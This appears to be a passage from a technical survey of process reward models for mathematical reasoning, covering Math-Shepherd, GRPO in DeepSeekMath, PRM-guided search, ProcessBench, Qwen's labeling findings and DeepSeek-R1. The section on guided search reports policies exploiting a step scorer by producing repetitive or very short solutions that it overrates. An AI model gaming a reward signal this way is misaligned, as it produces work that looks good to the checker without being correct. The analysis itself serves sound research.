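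The reward model also had to be strong enough for the policy whose solutions it scored. As the number of candidate solutions grew, 7-billion-parameter reward models selected less accurately, while 70-billion-parameter models selected more accurately. When a small reward model scored a large policy's solutions, its selections were worse than a majority vote.

The headline gain for OmegaPRM overstates the PRM's contribution, because most of the gain came from voting. Luo and colleagues reported that their method raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Gemini Pro model on MATH-500 from 51% to 69.4%. The 51% is for single solutions, while the 69.4% is for a PRM-weighted vote over 64. An ordinary vote over 64 solutions already reached 67.2%, so voting accounted for 16.2 points of the gain and the PRM for the other 2.2, or 11 problems. With the open model Gemma 2 27B, the PRM accounted for 3.5 of the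 15.9 points gained.

Automatic labels sometimes seemed better than human ones. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, a PRM trained on automatically labelled data chose better MATH solutions than one trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* suggests two reasons: GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, so they differed from those of the open models under test, and the automatic dataset was four times as large.

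In Google's tests, the advantage did not carry over to Gemini Pro. The weighted vote got 67.6% right with a PRM trained on PRM800K and 67.2% with one trained on the public *Math-Shepherd* data. The ordinary vote also got 67.2%. Google then used the exhaustive method to label solutions from its own Gemini model, and the result was again 67.2%, so unfamiliar solutions can't be the full explanation.

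The two groups also disagree about soft labels. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. *Math-Shepherd* had found no substantial difference, but it judged its PRMs by the final answers they selected, and a PRM can get better at rating individual steps without selecting many more correct answers.

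### Step scores as a training reward

*Math-Shepherd* also used the step scores to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. It also trains a second model, the critic, to predict future reward, and uses the prediction as a baseline. In the usual version, an ORM gives a reward at the end of the solution, but *Math-Shepherd* had its PRM give one at the end of every step.

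The team started from two seven-billion-parameter models already fine-tuned on mathematics and tested them on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets, with one solution per problem. For comparison, it tried rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a model generates eight solutions to each question and is trained on those with the right final answer.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
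|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with ORM | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Step-by-step PPO with PRM | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

This was an improvement over the earlier DeepMind experiment, where training with a PRM had brought no advantage. Mistral-7B gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on MATH. Most of both gains (3.9 and 2.7 points) came from PPO with an ORM, and the step scores added the remaining 2.3 and 1.7 points. The paper gives a single result for each method and doesn't report how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

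The experiment supports learned step scores over the ORM's learned outcome score. It can't show whether either would have beaten a rule-checked outcome reward, because the table has no PPO run in which a program checks the answer. Rejection sampling does use answer checking, but it learns only from correct solutions that the starting model wrote, whereas PPO also learns from failures and keeps sampling from the improving policy.

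Training also made the scorer less useful. Before PPO, the PRM's choice among 256 Mistral-7B solutions was right on 37.3% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. Afterwards, the PRM got 41.1%, voting got 42.3%, and a PRM-weighted vote got 43.5%. The team thought the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy, and suggested repeating the whole cycle with a new one.

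### GRPO and the comparison in DeepSeekMath

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), released two months after *Math-Shepherd*, described a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from DeepSeek. The training data for its reward model followed the *Math-Shepherd* method, and Zhihong Shao, Peiyi Wang, Runxin Xu and Y. Wu worked on both papers.

The paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without the critic. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory, and it is hard to train when the only reward comes after the last token. GRPO instead samples a group of solutions to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. With an outcome reward $r_i$ for each of $G$ solutions, the advantage of every token $t$ in solution $i$ is

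$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. In the earlier example of four solutions with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become 1.73 for the right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one.

With process rewards, a PRM gives step $j$ of solution $i$ the reward $r_{i,j}$. GRPO normalizes these over $\mathbf{R}$, the collection of all step rewards in the group. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later steps:

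$$\tilde{r}_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\operatorname{std}(\mathbf{R})} \qquad\qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{j \,:\, \text{end}(j) \,\ge\, t} \tilde{r}_{i,j}$$

Here $\text{end}(j)$ is the position of the last token of step $j$. For example, in a group of two three-step solutions, the PRM might score the steps of solution A at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and those of solution B at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The six scores then have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.33.

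| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A: score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Solution A: advantage | 1.84 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Solution B: score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Solution B: advantage | −1.84 | −2.76 | −1.53 |

The largest penalty falls on step 2 of solution B, where the solution goes wrong. The outcome formula would have given all three of B's steps the same advantage. Credit assignment is still far from perfect, because B's first step gets a strong negative advantage despite its score of 0.9. If both solutions open with the same sentence, the two updates to it largely cancel out, which is reasonable, but if only B opens that way, training discourages a good opening because of what came after it. Extra steps that score above the group's average can also raise the advantages of all the steps before them.

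*DeepSeekMath* compared GRPO with process rewards to GRPO with outcome rewards on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Process rewards did better on both benchmarks, which the paper attributed to their finer-grained feedback. It reported the comparison as training curves, without a table of final scores. Both versions used learned reward models. The paper used answer checking only in two forms of rejection sampling, which reinforce all correct solutions equally and don't penalize wrong ones. GRPO with outcome rewards beat both forms, but it differed from them in both the algorithm and the source of the reward. The paper did not test GRPO with answer checking, the combination DeepSeek later used to train R1 on mathematics.

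GRPO training raised the larger model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Correct answers became more common among the model's samples, which improved majority voting, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer among many samples did not increase. The team took this to mean that reinforcement learning had made existing abilities more reliable without adding fundamental new ones.

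It also tested a way to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changed. After a round of training, it collected new solutions from the improved policy, continued training the reward model on them together with 10% of the older data, and then trained the policy again. Performance rose further, mostly in the first round. Updating a PRM this way requires a new batch of step labels each time.

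### Search guided by step scores

DeepMind's early attempt at guided search, where the scorer picks each next step, increased the error on GSM8K. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind studied when guided search helps. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy and tested it on MATH-500.

In "Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" (2024), Snell et al. first trained a PRM on PRM800K, but even best-of-N sampling was enough to exploit its errors. They suspected that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset. They therefore trained a new PRM on soft labels, which they estimated by sampling sixteen solutions per question and sixteen completions per step, and compared three ways of using it.

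The simplest search method was best-of-N with a PRM-weighted vote. In beam search with a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the policy generates 16 possible first steps, the search keeps the four with the highest PRM scores, and the policy generates four continuations of each. The cycle repeats with these 16 new candidates until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed. Lookahead search has the policy generate up to $k$ further steps before scoring a step, and uses the PRM's score at the end of them. Each candidate then takes $k+1$ times as much compute.

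Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N on small budgets. As the budget approached 256 solutions, this advantage disappeared, and beam search often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search, the most elaborate method, generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

The averages combine problems with very different results. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 solutions to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by the policy's success rate. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently more accurate than best-of-N. In the hardest group, no method made much progress.

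They attribute the decline on easy problems to exploitation of the PRM. The policy already solves most of these problems and the PRM already scores most solutions correctly, so a stronger search mainly finds text that the PRM scores too highly. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. On problems of medium difficulty, the policy rarely reaches the answer on its own, so steering it towards promising steps is worth the risk of exploitation. This may also explain DeepMind's earlier result, since its policy already solved most GSM8K problems.

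With the best search method chosen for each level of difficulty, the system came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with 64 solutions per problem while using only 16. That count excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty, eight times the largest search budget. Snell and colleagues acknowledge the omission and suggest training a model to predict difficulty directly. Without such a shortcut, the fourfold reduction shows only what is possible in principle.

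Snell and colleagues also found that the best way to rank finished solutions was to use only the PRM's score after the last step. This makes sense for soft labels, since the last score is an estimate of whether the answer is right. Used this way, the PRM works like an ORM, yet it still beat an actual ORM, by a margin that grew with the number of samples. The researchers suggest that step labels may help mainly by teaching the scorer better internal representations during training. If so, a PRM's advantage in choosing solutions doesn't show that its intermediate scores are useful on their own.

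Later work confirmed that no search method is always best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method depended on the policy, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. With a suitable method, a one-billion-parameter model could beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open models and also found that none was always best.

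### Expectations in late 2024 and the claim about o1

By the autumn of 2024, step scores had improved selection in most published comparisons and training in two, and step labels no longer required human annotators. *DeepSeekMath* had listed efficient construction of high-quality PRMs as one of three important directions for reward models. Lu and colleagues planned to use their automatic labels for step-by-step PPO. Snell and colleagues suggested feeding the results of search back into the policy so that it could keep improving itself.

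OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. According to OpenAI, this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. The announcement doesn't mention the reward or process reward models. The summary of a talk by three OpenAI researchers the following month, also titled *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), likewise describes reinforcement learning, sub-steps and error correction.

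On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with a single sample, 83% with a vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a "learned scoring function" ranked 1,000 samples. The scoring function could have been a PRM, since OpenAI had built a strong one the year before, but an ORM would fit the description equally well. The function was not used for the single-sample answers, on which o1's 74% compares with about 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes to the policy. A PRM might have supplied the reward for the policy's training, but OpenAI did not disclose whether one did.

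After the release, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little explicit information about the training. It reported that observers suspected OpenAI had used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning.

In January 2025, *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a test set for step scorers, presented a guess about o1's training as fact. It opens by citing the success of recent models trained with reinforcement learning, including o1, and calls PRMs "a key factor behind their successes". The sentence cites papers by Uesato and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues, and the *Math-Shepherd* team. All three appeared in 2022 or 2023, before o1 existed, and none contains evidence about how OpenAI trained it.

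## Qwen's findings on step labels and on how step scorers are tested

By late 2024, many groups were training PRMs on Monte Carlo labels and testing them with best-of-N. Both the labels and the test depend on final answers, so neither shows directly whether a PRM can tell a sound step from a faulty one. Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, built a test that measures this ability directly. Using it, the team found that Monte Carlo labels locate errors poorly, and that a PRM can do fairly well at best-of-N while missing most errors.

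### A test of finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first error, if there was one. The problems come from GSM8K (400 solutions), MATH (1,000) and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions. The model under test must identify the first faulty step or report that every step is correct.

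One problem asks for the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Its third step then uses the rule $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which lacks a minus sign, and the final answer is 28 instead of 152. To be correct, a model must identify the third step as the first error. Later steps don't count because people can reasonably disagree about whether they are correct, for example when a solution wrongly finds $x = 2$ and then does flawless algebra with it.

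The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated so often on olympiad problems that the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed on them. Among the remaining Omni-MATH solutions that contained an error, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may still be wrong and that the discarded solutions may have been the hardest.

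The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the model correctly locates the error, and $b$ is the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. One PRM that Qwen later tested accepted 95% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors. The ordinary average of these is 49.5, but the F1 is 7.7.

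Zheng and colleagues tested published PRMs, a PRM they trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and general language models prompted to read a solution and judge its steps (LLM-as-a-judge). The table gives F1 scores for some models of each kind.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
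| Qwen's PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview as judge | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini as judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The Skywork PRM and the PRM trained on human labels perform about equally well on grade-school problems, but the human-label PRM scores more than twice as high on Omni-MATH. It was trained only on MATH problems, so it had no special preparation for olympiad questions. The best judges are reasoning models, which write out an analysis before giving a verdict. They therefore take much more compute to run than a PRM, which only outputs a number after each step.

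### Why a Monte Carlo label is not a verdict on the step

A month later, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) described what had gone wrong with Qwen's own PRMs. The team had followed the *Math-Shepherd* recipe on a larger scale, with about 500,000 problems, six to eight solutions per problem, and eight completions per step. It then had the PRMs choose among eight solutions from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy on seven benchmarks. The PRMs trained on hard and soft Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.5% and 64.4% accuracy, and a third, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, averaged 64.9%. All three did worse than a majority vote over the same solutions, which averaged 66.2%. On ProcessBench, however, the PRM trained on human labels had an F1 of 56.5, compared with 40.2 for both PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels.

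Zhang and colleagues explain that a Monte Carlo label estimates a step's value, which is a forecast of what a particular completer will do next. Whether the step is correct depends only on that step and the ones before it. In the cosine problem, if a completer notices the missing minus sign and reaches 152, the faulty third step gets a hard label of "correct". The second step, which reduces 568° to 208°, is sound, but it is labelled "incorrect" if all eight completions then make the sign error. Running more completions doesn't remove the problem, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the value.

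To measure the effect, the team trained PRMs on labels from different sources.

| Source of labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, public *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| LLM-as-a-judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
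| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The comparison between Monte Carlo labels and the judge is the cleanest, because both labeled the same solutions. Monte Carlo labels did better by 13 points on GSM8K and worse by 16 on Omni-MATH. This fits the *Math-Shepherd* team's own check of its grade-school labels. On grade-school problems, a completer seldom fails after a correct step or recovers from a wrong one, so a step's value nearly matches its correctness.

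On the harder problems in OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels passed only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels passed 97.1%. The low pass rate is what one would expect from a scorer that has learned to estimate value, since even a flawless start on an olympiad problem often ends in failure. But the PRM trained on the public *Math-Shepherd* data erred in the opposite direction, passing 93.8% of the correct solutions and locating only 7.4% of the errors.

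The lead of the human labels is harder to interpret because PRM800K differs from Qwen's data in its problems and in the model that wrote the solutions, as well as in who labeled them. Its labelers also stopped at the first error, and ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. Still, the human-labeled set had less than a third as many samples and covered only MATH problems, so its lead can't be due to size or breadth.

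### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

Qwen's remedy, consensus filtering, keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a judge model place the first error at the same step. Qwen prompted the judge, the general language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to analyze each paragraph in turn and stop at the first error. Of the 860,000 samples, about 350,000 (40%) remained after filtering. A PRM trained on them scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 40.1 when trained on the full set with Monte Carlo labels and 46.5 when trained on the full set with the judge's labels.

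Agreement is informative because two methods that are both wrong can pick different places. Suppose each method finds the right place 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four wrong places at random. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right in 36% of cases and will agree on a wrong place in 4%. The filter keeps 40% of the data, and 90% of what it keeps is correct. Real mistakes are not fully independent. When a solution contains a subtle error but reaches the right answer, completions from its later steps will usually succeed, and the judge may miss the error too.

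At this size, filtering only matched the judge's labels. It also didn't save any labeling, because both methods had to process all 860,000 samples first. The benefit was much larger when the team filtered a set of three million samples down to 1.5 million:

| Training data | F1, soft labels | F1, hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million samples, unfiltered | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| 1.5 million samples, filtered | 49.3 | 66.5 |

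The 66.5 is 10 points above the result with human labels. It is also 20 points above the result with 350,000 filtered samples, so the amount of clean data seems to matter a great deal, although the paper doesn't isolate its effect.

The table also helps with the disagreement between the *Math-Shepherd* and Google teams about soft and hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found no difference before filtering, which they attribute to noise hiding any effect, and a large advantage for hard labels afterwards. Soft labels give many perfectly correct steps a target below 1, which obscures the distinction between correct and incorrect steps that the PRM is supposed to learn. This argument assumes that the PRM is meant to judge correctness. Someone who wants it to estimate value would have no reason to round the labels.

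The team tried stricter rules for hard labels on the three million unfiltered samples because the usual rule, which requires only one success in eight completions, seems lax. F1 fell from 40.2 with the usual rule to 36.6 when more than half of the completions had to succeed, and to 29.5 when all eight had to. Best-of-8 accuracy also fell, from 65.5% to 64.4%.

The arithmetic of sampling suggests why. A correct step with a value of 0.75 almost always passes the usual rule, but all eight completions succeed only 10% of the time, so the strictest rule would mislabel nine in ten such steps. In Qwen's data, labeling correct steps as wrong apparently did more damage than accepting wrong ones.

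### How best-of-N can reward a poor step scorer

When Qwen compared step scorers trained on labels from different sources, the one trained on its Monte Carlo labels ranked first at best-of-8 but third of four at finding errors. The one trained on human labels ranked first at finding errors and third at best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the best-of-N test, which counts a correct final answer as a success regardless of the steps that led to it.

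Right answers with faulty reasoning are common. The team sampled solutions from its seven-billion-parameter policy and manually checked a random selection of those with correct answers. The share with at least one faulty step was 5.1% on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. The rates in ProcessBench, which uses solutions from twelve models, are similar at 3.5%, 18.8%, 32.2% and 51.8%, in the same order. A good PRM should give all of these solutions low scores. But best-of-N scores only the final answer, so a PRM that overlooks the faulty step and picks such a solution gets credit, while one that rejects it and picks a solution with a wrong answer does not.

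Qwen's team tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer but a faulty step. Their accuracy in locating the error was 22.2% when trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels, 26.2% on the judge's labels and 38.2% on human labels. The ranking was reversed in the best-of-8 results, which were 65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9% respectively.

Zhang and colleagues overstate the contrast when they call the two trends completely opposite, because the PRM trained on the public *Math-Shepherd* data came last on both tests, with 3.8% and 64.3%. The best-of-8 results also span less than two points, so it is safer to conclude that best-of-8 barely distinguishes PRMs that differ tenfold in their ability to catch this kind of error.

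The team also looked at where each PRM's lowest score falls within a solution. The lowest score has the most influence on which solution wins, whether the step scores are multiplied or the minimum is taken. It fell on the last step, which usually states the answer, in 42% to 55% of responses for four published PRMs and in about 18% for Qwen's released PRMs. The paper concludes that tuning PRMs for best-of-N has turned them into something like outcome reward models.

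The measurement is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the explanation. Two other PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels had their lowest score on the last step in fewer than 10% of responses, compared with 26.8% for the PRM trained on human labels. The team also didn't examine how other groups had tuned their models. And if a PRM estimates value, its scores should fall as a failing solution nears its end, because the chance of recovery shrinks, even if nobody tuned the PRM for best-of-N.

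The distinction between value and correctness also affects how to combine step scores. For a value estimator, the last score alone should work best, as Snell and colleagues had found with soft labels. Qwen's PRM trained on three million samples with hard Monte Carlo labels scored 65.5% with the product of step scores and 66.9% with only the last score, compared with 66.2% for majority voting. Its early result below majority voting was therefore partly due to the product rule, which did not suit that PRM. With the human-labeled PRM, the minimum worked best (65.6%) and the last score worst (64.7%). However, three published PRMs trained in the *Math-Shepherd* manner did slightly worse with the last score than with the product.

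### The PRMs that Qwen released

Qwen released two PRMs, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, both trained with consensus filtering and hard labels. The next table compares them with majority voting and with Qwen's 72-billion-parameter ORM. For the ProcessBench column, the team had the ORM score each partial solution as if it were complete.

| Scorer | Best of 8, 7B policy | Best of 8, 72B policy | Best of 64, 7B policy | ProcessBench F1 |
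|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2% | 70.2% | 56.3% | – |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 67.6% | 69.9% | 56.1% | 73.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 69.3% | 70.7% | 59.2% | 78.3 |
| Qwen ORM, 72B | 68.9% | 70.8% | 60.5% | 38.9 |

The best-of-64 column covers a different and harder set of benchmarks, so its figures are lower.

The released PRMs were much better at finding errors than earlier ones. The smaller PRM also outscored the model that had judged its training data, which scored an F1 of 61.2 when prompted as a judge. Only o1-mini did better than the 72B PRM.

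This improved answer selection very little. The 72B PRM has twice the ORM's F1 but beats it by only 0.4 points with the smaller policy. The two are level with the larger policy, and the ORM leads by 1.3 points at best-of-64. That last gap comes entirely from the 2024 AIME, where the ORM chose the right answer to 11 of 30 problems and the PRM to 7. On the other five benchmarks, the PRM is ahead by about a point on average. These differences are too small to settle which kind of scorer picks better answers. The smaller PRM lost narrowly to majority voting in two of the three settings, so the improvement over Qwen's first attempts holds mainly for the 7B policy at best-of-8.

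Guided search gave much the same result. With a general-purpose seven-billion-parameter policy, the team had the 72B PRM pick the best of eight candidates for each step. Accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% when the ORM picked among eight finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the step most likely to be correct isn't always the one most likely to lead to the answer. They suggest that value models, which estimate the chance of reaching the answer, may suit search better, either alone or combined with PRMs.

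The lessons paper is about labeling and evaluation. Its experiments involve no reinforcement learning on step scores, so it reports no reward hacking in training and does not test how a policy would respond to such rewards. Its limitations section calls the best practices for using PRMs in reinforcement learning unexplored. Its results still give reason for caution about using step scores as rewards, since a PRM that rejects more than half of all correct olympiad solutions would presumably penalize good work.

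### Work on noisy labels in 2026

Qwen's filter discards more than half of the data. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, tried to repair the labels instead. They first compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human ones on part of PRM800K. The labels matched for 65.5% of steps when a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote the completions, and for 63.1% when a 32-billion-parameter general model did. A stronger model is less likely to fail after a correct step but more likely to recover from a faulty one, so using a stronger model doesn't guarantee better labels.

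Their first repair deals with recoveries. A language model checks whether each successful completion explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the cosine problem, a completion that restored the minus sign would no longer count in favor of the third step.

The second repair happens during training. After a first round, the PRM rescores its own training data, and its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a set amount. Three such rounds follow, with the permitted difference shrinking from 0.3 to 0.1.

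On ProcessBench, F1 rose from 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the first repair and 57.4 after the second. In one test solution, the policy factors 10,101 into 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain labels gave this step 89 out of 100, and the one trained after both repairs gave it 36.

Xie and colleagues justify the second repair by saying that little noise remains after the first, so when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is probably wrong. But in their own check, with the models they used to build the training set, only 69% of the corrected labels matched the human ones. Letting a PRM overrule its labels could also reinforce its mistakes, though the 13-point gain suggests that it mostly removed them. The final F1 is still well below the 73.5 of Qwen's 7B PRM, which trained on about twelve times as many samples.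 The team attributes the gap mainly to this difference in data, but did not test its method beyond 128,000 solutions.

The repaired PRM chose correctly among eight solutions from a 14-billion-parameter policy 75.9% of the time, up from 71.5% with plain labels. Although its F1 had nearly doubled, it did about as well as majority voting, which got 75.8% without a scorer. Like Qwen, the team did not try its PRM in reinforcement learning.

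*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies problems that combine text and images, treats a "correct" label as less trustworthy when fewer completions from that step succeed. If all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the outset, one success in eight completions gives an expected rate of 0.2, and seven in eight give 0.8. The method therefore flags steps with low success rates, which will include sound steps in hard problems.

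Researchers still disagree about what a PRM should predict. Xie and colleagues hold that a step's correctness doesn't depend on any policy, so for them every influence of the completer is noise. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, define the target as the probability of success, which does depend on the policy. For them the trouble starts when one policy $\pi_1$ produces the labels and another, $\pi_2$, writes the solutions that the PRM will score. If $r$ is the PRM's score and $q^{\pi}$ is the true probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds from the present step, the error is

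$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2})$$

The first bracket is the PRM's error in predicting the policy it learned from, and the second is the difference between the policies. When $\pi_1$ is the stronger policy, the second bracket is positive and the scores are too high. The team confirmed this with a weak two-billion-parameter policy and found that the overestimate was larger on unfamiliar problems. To reduce it, the team averages several PRMs, giving more weight to those that best fit held-out data and to those with lower scores. This improves the PRM's predictions but not its ability to tell whether a step is correct.

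The choice of test still affects which PRM looks better. In *SAPO* (2026), which trains small models and their verifiers over several rounds, the verifiers got steadily better at predicting step labels while their best-of-N results declined. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) extends step-level testing to agents that use tools. Models with higher step accuracy generally had higher final accuracy, but some with similar final accuracy differed markedly in step accuracy. Selection worked best when it used both step-level and final-outcome signals.

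Step labels that take less compute to produce have improved but have not displaced Qwen's. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) rewards steps that move the model towards the reference answer, and its labels consistently beat Monte Carlo labels on ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reported a PRM that beat Qwen's on the MATH part of ProcessBench. Qwen's PRM, by then more than a year and a half old, still had the best overall score in that comparison, while a PRM trained on automatic pseudo-labels scored very low overall.

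## What DeepSeek-R1 reported in January 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a reasoning model trained without step scores, a year after its own researchers had reported gains from them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two main models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with programs checking its final answers. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, went through several more stages of training. One paragraph near the end of the paper explains, without measurements, why the team gave up on PRMs.

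### Training R1-Zero on final answers

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. The team began reinforcement learning without first doing supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They used a short template that required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The template gave no advice on how to reason, because the team wanted to see what the training would produce by itself.

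The algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ solutions to each problem and compares their rewards. Training maximizes the average over problems of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of solution $i$, and $\rho_i$ is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clip limits how much one batch can change the policy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, raising a correct solution's probability by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. The last term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy has to change a lot over thousands of updates, so the team periodically replaced the reference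 model with the latest policy.

The advantage $A_i$ was calculated from two rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether a boxed answer matched the reference or whether code passed test cases. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags. Neither reward depended on whether each step of the reasoning was sound.

*Nature* published a version of the paper later in 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplement describes the training problems, which consisted of about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. For mathematics, the reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The team left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

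On the 2024 AIME, R1-Zero's accuracy with a single sample rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and a majority vote over 64 samples reached 86.7%. The version of o1 that OpenAI had announced in September scored 74.4% and 83.3% on the same two measures. The competition has only 30 problems, so the two majority-vote scores differ by one problem. R1-Zero's solutions also grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although R1-Zero was not rewarded for using them.

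R1-Zero combined GRPO with answer checking, while *DeepSeekMath* had tested GRPO only with learned reward models. R1-Zero showed that answer checking could take a strong base model most of the way to the best published results. But it also used a far larger model and much longer solutions, so its improvement over *DeepSeekMath* doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reward.

### DeepSeek's reasons for giving up on PRMs

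The paragraph on PRMs appears under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts". It lists three limitations and then gives a verdict on the team's own experiments.

One limitation is that fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Line breaks worked well enough as step boundaries in short mathematical solutions, but they are only a convention, and it is less clear what should count as a step in a plan or a long exploration of a puzzle. Answer checking avoids the problem because it doesn't require dividing the solution into steps.

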